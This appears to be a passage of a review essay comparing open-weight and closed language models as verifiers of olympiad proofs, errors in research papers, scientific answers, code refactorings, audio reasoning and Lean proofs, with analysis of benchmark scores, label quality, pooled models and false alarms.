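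Training on inserted errors can go wrong in a more basic way, as the results in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* illustrate. The researchers had a language model turn correct olympiad solutions into flawed ones worth a chosen number of points. The same model then criticised and revised each flawed proof until it judged that the errors matched the intended grade. Two experts graded 50 of the results, and 83% of the intended grades were within a point of theirs. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on such proofs. These are the weighted kappa scores:

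| Model | With reference, before | With reference, after | Without reference, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Training improved both models' grading when they had a reference solution, and the smaller one went from useless to about the larger one's starting level. Without a reference, both ended near chance. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model had scored 0.44 without a reference in the study's main comparison, so if the settings were comparable, training may have damaged its ability to grade unaided.

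The way the team made the proofs suggests why. In the parts of a flawed proof that were supposed to earn full marks, the model that wrote it could closely paraphrase the reference solution, so a difference from the reference was a strong sign of an inserted error. A grader can learn to look for differences without learning to judge an argument. That skill is useless without a reference, and it would also fail on a correct proof that takes a different approach.

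Even the gain with a reference may partly reflect familiarity with the problems. The synthetic proofs come from four competitions, including the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which is also the source of the human-graded test.

### Whether the teacher limits the student

Much of this training involves closed models, so an open verifier might inherit their limits. Wu and colleagues argue that verifiers that learn from a stronger model's labels are "ultimately bounded by the teachers' capacity". This seems roughly right for a student that copies one verdict per proof, because every error the teacher misses is labeled a sound step in the training data.

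A teacher can, however, produce labels that are more accurate than its single verdicts. If it finds a certain error in 20% of its attempts, sixteen independent attempts will find it at least once about 97% of the time. A second check then has to remove the false alarms, which is easier than finding errors from scratch. DeepSeek produces its automatic labels this way. A student trained on such labels can learn to find in one attempt what its teacher found in sixteen. The method can't label errors that the teacher never finds, however many attempts it makes.

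*ProofVerifier* (2026) takes its labels from agreement among several language models, with human audits, and reports that this cuts annotation work more than twelvefold. Using several models helps only if they miss different errors, because an error that all of them overlook would still be labelled as sound reasoning unless an auditor caught it.

Training labels can also come from a source other than the teacher model. Open models wrote many of the checks used to train OPV, but experts' labels determined which ones were kept. In LeanPRM, Claude wrote the proofs and the Lean proof checker identified the steps that failed. After the longer training run, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.7 on LeanPRM-Bench, compared with 71.7 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had written most of the training proofs.

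The test on which the student outscored its teacher may overstate the student's ability. All four closed models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. Either these proofs contain errors that all four models missed, or some of the labels are wrong or follow an unusual standard. In the second case, a model trained on similar labels would score higher by repeating their mistakes. On the olympiad proofs with human grades, the same student scored about 9 points below Sonnet.

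A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same proofs, one with labels from a closed model and the other with labels from Lean or an expert. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not run this test, and say they therefore can't tell how much of their gain comes from better labels and how much from practice on proofs.

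## Finding errors in research papers

Research papers are harder to check than olympiad proofs because they are longer, they make claims in prose and algorithms as well as in theorems, and nobody has a complete list of their errors. In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* introduced MathErrataBench, the broadest recent comparison of open and closed models on this task. GPT-6 Astra, the best closed model, scored 26 points higher than GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, but it also scored 23 points higher than the next closed model, so the gap mostly reflects the lead of one model.

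### Where the known issues come from

The test uses 200 preprints from arXiv, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate solutions. Authors often replace a preprint with a corrected version, and most of the 717 known issues were found by starting from such corrections. Each issue is a single mathematical defect that a reader could find in the earlier version, such as a false claim or a proof step that doesn't follow. Typos, style and omitted routine algebra don't count. Almost a third of the issues are overclaims. One paper, for example, claims in a theorem that an error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power.

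These are mistakes that authors made by accident, unlike the inserted errors in PRMBench. But the list is incomplete, because it depends largely on what the authors noticed and fixed.

A model receives a paper's full source text and returns a list of issues, each with a location, a type, a severity and an explanation. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then decides which known issues the list matches. The main score is the share of known issues that the first model found, including those whose severity it misjudged.

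Scores can change considerably depending on how strictly a judge matches a model's description of an error to the known one. An earlier test in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and no model found much more than a fifth of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports much better results on 26 of those papers. It attributes the improvement both to newer models and to a grader that accepts a mathematically equivalent description of the same error.

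MathErrataBench rates the severity of an issue by how much work it would take to fix. A minor issue has a short, routine fix, while a moderate one needs a new argument or a somewhat weaker claim. An issue is serious if fixing it would take an essentially new proof or sacrifice much of the result, or if it has no known fix. Being in a side lemma or the main theorem does not by itself make a mistake minor or serious.

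### One closed model far ahead

The table covers all eleven models. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the number after the slash is how many are used for each token. The counts of serious issues are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Weights | Size | Effort | Issues found (%) | Serious issues found (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | undisclosed | maximum | 77.4 | 45 |
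| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | undisclosed | medium | 54.1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | undisclosed | maximum | 53.8 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | undisclosed | medium | 51.9 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 743 / 40 | maximum | 51.5 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 2,800 / 104 | maximum | 48.8 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | open | 1,020 / 42 | maximum | 36.8 | 30 |
| K2-Horizon | open | 375 / 23 | maximum | 35.7 | 26 |
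| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 552 / 16 | maximum | 33.5 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | 320 / 18 | maximum | 30.7 | 27 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | closed | undisclosed | medium | 21.6 | 25 |

With 717 issues, two equally good models could easily differ by 5 points by chance, so the three closed models just above GLM-5.3 are tied with it. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a closed model, found fewer issues than any open model, though it belongs to Google's cheaper line and ran at medium effort.

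Size explains only part of the ranking among the open models. GLM-5.3 scored 21 points higher than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, but Kimi K3, which is almost four times as large as GLM-5.3, found slightly fewer issues than GLM-5.3 did.

The stricter score counts an issue only if the model also got its severity and type right and, for an issue with a formal result, named the correct one. Astra scored 42.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 30.1%, and Kimi K3, the best open model, 26.5%. The gap between the best closed and open models narrows to about 16 points because every score falls by roughly half.

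### Serious issues and algorithms

Astra found 45 serious issues and GLM-5.3 found 42. This difference is too small to show that Astra is better at finding them, because if two equally good models disagreed on only three issues, the same model would find all three one time in four. The other closed models each found fewer serious issues than GLM-5.3. Of the 670 minor and moderate issues, Astra found 76% and GLM-5.3 found 49%.

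GLM-5.3 was the only open model that nearly matched Astra on serious issues. Kimi K3 found 13 fewer serious issues than Astra, a gap of 28 points, about the same as its gap on all issues.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on where the mistake is. These are the percentages of mistakes that the four strongest closed models and the two strongest open ones found. Another 35 issues fall outside the three types.

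| Model | Weights | Formal results (476) | Prose claims (131) | Algorithms (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 78.6 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 60.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 61.3 | 45.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 58.4 | 36.6 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 57.1 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 55.0 | 38.9 | 34.7 |

Astra leads GLM-5.3 by 22 points on formal results, 32 on prose claims and 40 on algorithms. Astra did almost equally well on all three, while most of the other models did much better on formal results than on the other two. Nearly all the models had trouble with prose claims. In one paper, the text claims faster convergence than the analysis proves, and a reader can only notice this by comparing the two passages.

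Excluding Astra, the best closed model leads the best open one by 4 points on formal results and 3 on prose claims. On algorithms, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 17 points higher than GLM-5.3, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores 8 points lower than GLM-5.3. These results are little evidence that closed models share an advantage.

### Can six weaker models replace a strong one?

The six open models together found 526 distinct issues, and Astra alone found 555. *K2-Horizon* presents this as a sign of how far open models trail. But pooling raised the open models' share of issues found from 51.5% to 73.4%, most of the way to Astra's 77.4%, and chance could explain the remaining 4-point gap.

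Still, the pool found much less than it would have if the models' misses were unrelated. Multiplying the six miss rates gives the share of issues that all six would then miss:

$$0.485\times0.512\times0.632\times0.643\times0.665\times0.693\approx 0.047.$$

If the models' misses were unrelated, the pool would have found about 95% of the issues, or 684. It found 158 fewer because the models tend to miss the same ones. All eleven models missed the same 72 issues, 57 of which were minor. With unrelated misses, the expected number missed by all eleven would be less than one.

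Several weaker checkers can therefore approach a strong one in the number of errors found, but each additional model adds less than its own score suggests. Their pooled reports are also harder to use, because an issue counts as found if any model reports it, as in the count of errors found by any of twelve prompts, and someone still has to separate the real issues from the false ones. The majority vote that Grayzel used with three cheap judges would remove some false alarms, but also every real issue that only one model noticed.

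Weaker models are more clearly useful as an addition to a strong one. The other ten models found 90 of the 162 issues that Astra missed. Two tests with planted errors also support this. In one, from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), closed models checked ten psychology papers. The best model found 71 of 100 errors, and all of the general-purpose models together found 91. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

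### Effort settings and extra reports

The effort settings favoured the open models. All six ran at maximum effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at medium and might have beaten GLM-5.3 at a higher setting. But Claude Opus 5.5 also ran at maximum and scored only 2 points more than GLM-5.3. Each model read each paper once, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

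The *K2-Horizon* team built one of the models it tested and could have made choices that suited its own model, but that model came fourth among the open ones, and the team had no obvious reason to favour Astra. The team also ran the open models on its own servers, which avoided the risk that outside hosts would make them perform worse. The judge is a more relevant concern because it comes from the same company as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team did not measure whether it is biased towards them. The corrected papers are public, so some models may also have been trained on them.

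The biggest weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalize false alarms. Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the other models reported 2 to 7. The average paper has 3.6 known issues, so a model that reports two per paper could match at most about 56% of them if each report covers one issue. Astra matched about 2.8 per paper, so roughly 12 of its reports per paper matched no known issue.

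Those 12 are not necessarily false alarms. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a similar test from 100 mathematics papers that their authors later corrected. They note that an unmatched report may describe a real error that the authors never noticed, or one they fixed without mentioning it. The number of unmatched reports is therefore only an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

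Litvak's results suggest that reporting more raises the score, but only to a limited extent. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, but GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments when it didn't use reasoning, and 71 with 512 comments at high reasoning effort. Astra probably leads both because it checks better and because it reports doubtful points more readily. Scoring only each model's five most confident reports would help to separate these two effects.

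Counting false alarms could change the comparison in either direction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models judged whether published articles contained "clear errors". gpt-oss-120B reported such errors in over 90% of the articles from six of eight journals, and Gemma 3 27B did so in almost all articles. Closed models raise false alarms too. Barkallah and colleagues also used 16 research proofs for which expert referees had listed the errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of those errors in a single run, and about a quarter of the errors it reported were not on the referees' lists.

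### Other comparisons on research papers

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight and closed models on papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. A model inserted errors into the papers, ranging from a changed sign in an equation to a flawed experimental design. In a manual check of 40 insertions, 33 were valid errors.

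The team compared two ways of using each model. One was a single prompt covering the whole paper. The other was OpenAIReview, a program from a University of Chicago lab that has the model read one passage at a time, compare it with the neighbouring passages and a running summary, and finally merge duplicate comments. These are the percentages of errors found in the 24 papers that all six models reviewed:

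| Model | Weights | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 59.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 54.3 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 31.0 | 55.8 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | closed | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 31.4 | 45.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | closed | 14.7 | 33.0 |

GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 29 points with the single prompt to 16 with OpenAIReview. As with the prompt ensembles for olympiad proofs, a better procedure helped the weaker model more. Part of the gain probably comes from models writing many more comments with OpenAIReview, since this test didn't penalise false alarms either.

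The clearest divide in the table is between the two expensive models and the four cheap ones. The cheap closed models did no better than the open ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, was the best of the four with OpenAIReview on the full set of 74 papers. Nguyen and colleagues included no large open model comparable to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and they ran every model without its reasoning mode. Their result therefore supports general strength as the explanation more than closed weights.

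The six models combined found 83.3% of the errors, almost 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. Because the six include GPT-5.5, this result doesn't show whether the weaker models could replace it. GPT-5.5 commented on about six paragraphs per paper that no other model mentioned, which suggests that the others would miss some of what it found.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms by also having each system review a copy of every paper with no inserted errors. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most of the twelve systems. But the only open-weight reviewers were two specialised models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which found fewer than 3% of the 357 inserted errors. GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt found 61% in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Because the open-weight reviewers were so small, this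 comparison gives almost no information about larger open models.

The same study found large differences among closed models. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. This 49-point range is nearly twice the gap between Astra and GLM-5.3. A detailed prompt raised Gemini's score to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's, so the range fell to 24 points.

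## Comparisons in science, code and formal mathematics

Closed models also score highest in tests on science, code, audio and formal proofs, mostly by less than 5 points. The tasks range in difficulty from matching a final answer to finding a flaw in an argument.

### Matching a final answer

*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell when two answers are equivalent. Its benchmark, SCI-VerifyBench, has 2,500 responses to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. The verifier compares each response's answer with a reference answer and doesn't judge the reasoning behind it. This can still be hard because the same answer can take many forms. A polynomial, for example, may be factorised or multiplied out. Three in ten of the responses are answers rewritten in a different but equivalent form.

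GPT-5 judged 84.9% of the responses correctly, compared with 81.2% for gpt-oss-120B, the best general open-weight model. The paper's text gives GPT-5's lead as more than 5 points, but its results show a lead of 3.8. With 2,500 responses, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Models that reason at length had no clear advantage. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 77.0 and the ordinary version 78.2. Qwen3-235B scored 75.6 and wrote about 4,600 tokens per verdict, while gpt-oss-120B wrote about 110 tokens. Zheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that the task mainly requires subject knowledge and only brief reasoning.

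A different prompt raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 70.3 to 78.1 on one test but lowered it from 85.9 to 79.5 on another, VerifyBench-Hard. Both changes are larger than GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B.

The team also trained two verifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from open Qwen3 models. They were first trained on short explanations by larger models, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and penalised overlong answers. They scored 85.4 and 86.3, level with GPT-5 or slightly above it.

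The verifiers' training examples came from the same collection as the test, which probably helped. The larger verifier beat GPT-5 by 5 points in both mathematics and physics, where the rewritten answers are hardest, but trailed it by more than 7 points in chemistry. Its results on two tests from other teams are better evidence. It scored 93.0 on VerifierBench, compared with 91.8 for GPT-5, and 90.3 on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 90.4. Training therefore closed the gap for this task, and the gain carried over to new tests better than LeanPRM's did on olympiad proofs, possibly because matching answers is a narrower skill.

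### Checking the derivation as well

*PRIME* tests verifiers on 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. The verifier receives the problem, the correct final answer and the full solution, then judges the solution's derivation and its final answer separately. It counts as accepting the solution only if it approves both.

One example asks for the area of a circle of radius 2. The solution uses the circumference formula, 2π*r*, and gets 4π, which happens to be the correct area. In a preliminary survey of model-written solutions, experts found that 17% had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

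The paper's text names gpt-oss-120B as the best open model, 7 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, its results list four open models with higher scores, and the best of them trails Gemini by only 1.5 points, a gap that could be due to chance. The table gives accuracy for some of the models:

| Model | Type | Final answer | Derivation and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 91.5 | 88.6 |
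| GPT-5, thinking | closed | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | open | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2, thinking | open | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | closed | 88.2 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | open | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | closed | 89.6 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | open | 87.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | open | 86.4 | 75.2 |

The models are within about 5 points of each other on final answers but more than 13 apart when the derivation also counts. Thinking raised the second score substantially, by almost 10 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far more than the gap between the best open and closed models. This is the opposite of the result on SCI-VerifyBench, probably because following a derivation takes more work than comparing two answers.

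The researchers' choice of solutions probably lowered gpt-oss-120B's score. They had the model judge each solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. This removed every solution it judged correctly all eight times, as well as any it got wrong every time.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often verifiers miss a flawed derivation that leads to a right answer. On these solutions, gpt-oss-120B was right 45.9% of the time and Qwen3-4B 22.1%. SCI-Verifier, which had matched GPT-5 at comparing answers, was right only 9.1% of the time. *PRIME* gives no results for closed models on this subset, so the gap between open and closed models could be wider there than the 1.5 points overall.

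Even an imperfect open verifier was useful for training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with gpt-oss-120B as the verifier. The model averaged 47.1% on seven tests when the reward required a sound derivation as well as a right answer, and 43.2% when it required only a right answer. The gain was uneven, and the score on one test fell by almost 10 points.

### Faulty changes to code

Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Programming tools can do this automatically, but they sometimes introduce errors. In one case, after the Eclipse editor moved a method to another class, the program printed 20 instead of 10.

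Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 such bugs in short Java programs. In 185 of them the new program doesn't compile, and in the other 41 it compiles but behaves differently. Each model saw the program before and after the change and had to say which kind of error had occurred, if any. To get credit for a change in behaviour, it also had to write a working test that gave different results on the two versions. These are the percentages of bugs that each model identified in one run:

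| Model | Type | All bugs | Compilation errors | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 96.5 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 94.7 | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | open | 80.5 | 77.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open | 75.7 | 72.4 | 90.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | open | 27.9 | 30.8 | 14.6 |

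Gemma-4-31B did better than two of the three closed models, although GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off. A much smaller open model, Llama-3.2-3B, identified none of the bugs and often failed to follow the required format.

gpt-oss-20B identified as many behaviour changes as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its deficit came entirely from compilation errors, which a programmer can find by running the compiler. The 13-point gap between gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5.4 would therefore matter little to someone who compiles the program first.

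The two models also missed different bugs. gpt-oss-20B identified 13 of the 14 that GPT-5.4 missed. Over five runs, it identified 92.9% of all the bugs at least once, only 4 percentage points less than GPT-5.4. As with the twelve prompts for olympiad proofs, it could recognise most of the errors, but not reliably. Taking the majority verdict hardly helped. With it, gpt-oss-20B scored 81.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 94.7%.

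Every case contains a bug, so these percentages are only catch rates. In a separate test with 50 correct refactorings, gpt-oss-20B accepted 43 and GPT-5.4, this time with some reasoning, accepted 48. Gheyi and colleagues did not run Gemma or Gemini on this test, so those models' high catch rates could be partly due to a general tendency to report more errors.

The bugs were also public, some of them since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The team reran gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5.4 after adding comments, unused variables and similar material to the original programs. The two models' accuracy changed by less than half a point, but the team warns that a model could still recognise a program altered this way. Gemini's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on new code.

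### Reasoning about sound

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models check reasoning about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. The model being tested hears the clip and marks each step of a model-written answer as right or wrong. A step may be wrong because of a sound that isn't in the clip, a misheard word or a bad inference. The test has 3,872 answers with 23,497 steps, 41% of which are flawed.

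The only closed critic, Gemini-3-Flash, scored highest overall, at 67.9. The best open-weight critics, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, scored 63.2 and 62.7. Gemini led the best open-weight critic by 3.3 points at marking every step and by 8.9 at finding the first error. The overall score also reflects how well a critic's judgements help choose between candidate answers.

These results used prompts with worked examples. Without the examples, Gemini's overall lead over Step-Audio-R1 fell from 4.7 points to 2.5.

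Some of that lead may come from the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another closed model labelled the steps first, and people then reviewed the answers on which the two disagreed, but only a sample of those on which they agreed. Gemini-3-Flash could benefit if it makes the same mistakes as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two best open critics were also at a disadvantage because they had written some of the answers and were worse at judging their own work than other models' work.

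### The quality of valid proofs

Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but a valid proof can still be badly written. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether models agree with the people who review contributions to Mathlib, the largest library of Lean mathematics.

The test uses 218 contributions that reviewers sent back for revision and later accepted. A judge scores the first and final versions separately, without knowing that it will see both. It rates five qualities, including how clearly the proof is structured and how well it uses results already in the library, which the judge can search. The judge agrees with the reviewers if it scores the accepted version higher. In one case, the first version proved a result already in Mathlib, and every judge preferred the accepted version, which replaced the proof with a one-line reference to that result.

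| Judge | Type | Agreement (%) | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 80.8 | 73.6–88.2 | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | 75.2 | 69.3–81.2 | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | open | 70.2 | 63.4–77.3 | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | open | 69.3 | 60.2–77.8 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 68.7 | 60.6–77.1 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 63.5 | 56.0–71.6 | $0.03 |

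Claude Sonnet 5 led the best open model by almost 11 points, but their intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The two best open models were effectively tied with GPT-5.4-mini. Rerunning a judge on the same contributions reversed between a fifth and almost half of its verdicts.

Caldwell had used Claude Sonnet 5 to pick contributions whose two versions differed substantially. This may have favoured differences that Sonnet notices easily. The three open judges are also small or inexpensive models, so the test doesn't show how a large open model would compare with Sonnet.

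### The gap by task

The next table compares the best closed and open general-purpose models on each task, excluding verifiers trained specifically for that task. The scoring methods differ, so points aren't equivalent across rows.

| Test | What the model judges | Best closed | Best open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-VerifyBench | Whether two answers are equivalent | 84.9 | 81.2 | 3.8 |
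| VerifierBench | Whether the final answer is right | 91.8 | 90.4 | 1.4 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Whether the final answer is right | 90.4 | 88.7 | 1.7 |
| PRIME | Whether the final answer is right | 91.8 | 91.4 | 0.4 |
| PRIME | Whether the derivation and answer are both right | 88.6 | 87.0 | 1.5 |
| Refactoring bugs | What kind of error a code change introduced | 99.6 | 96.5 | 3.1 |
| AudioProcessBench | Which steps are wrong | 74.8 | 71.5 | 3.3 |
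| AudioProcessBench | Where the first error is | 63.5 | 54.6 | 8.9 |
| ProofJudge | Which version of a valid proof is better | 80.8 | 70.2 | 10.6 |
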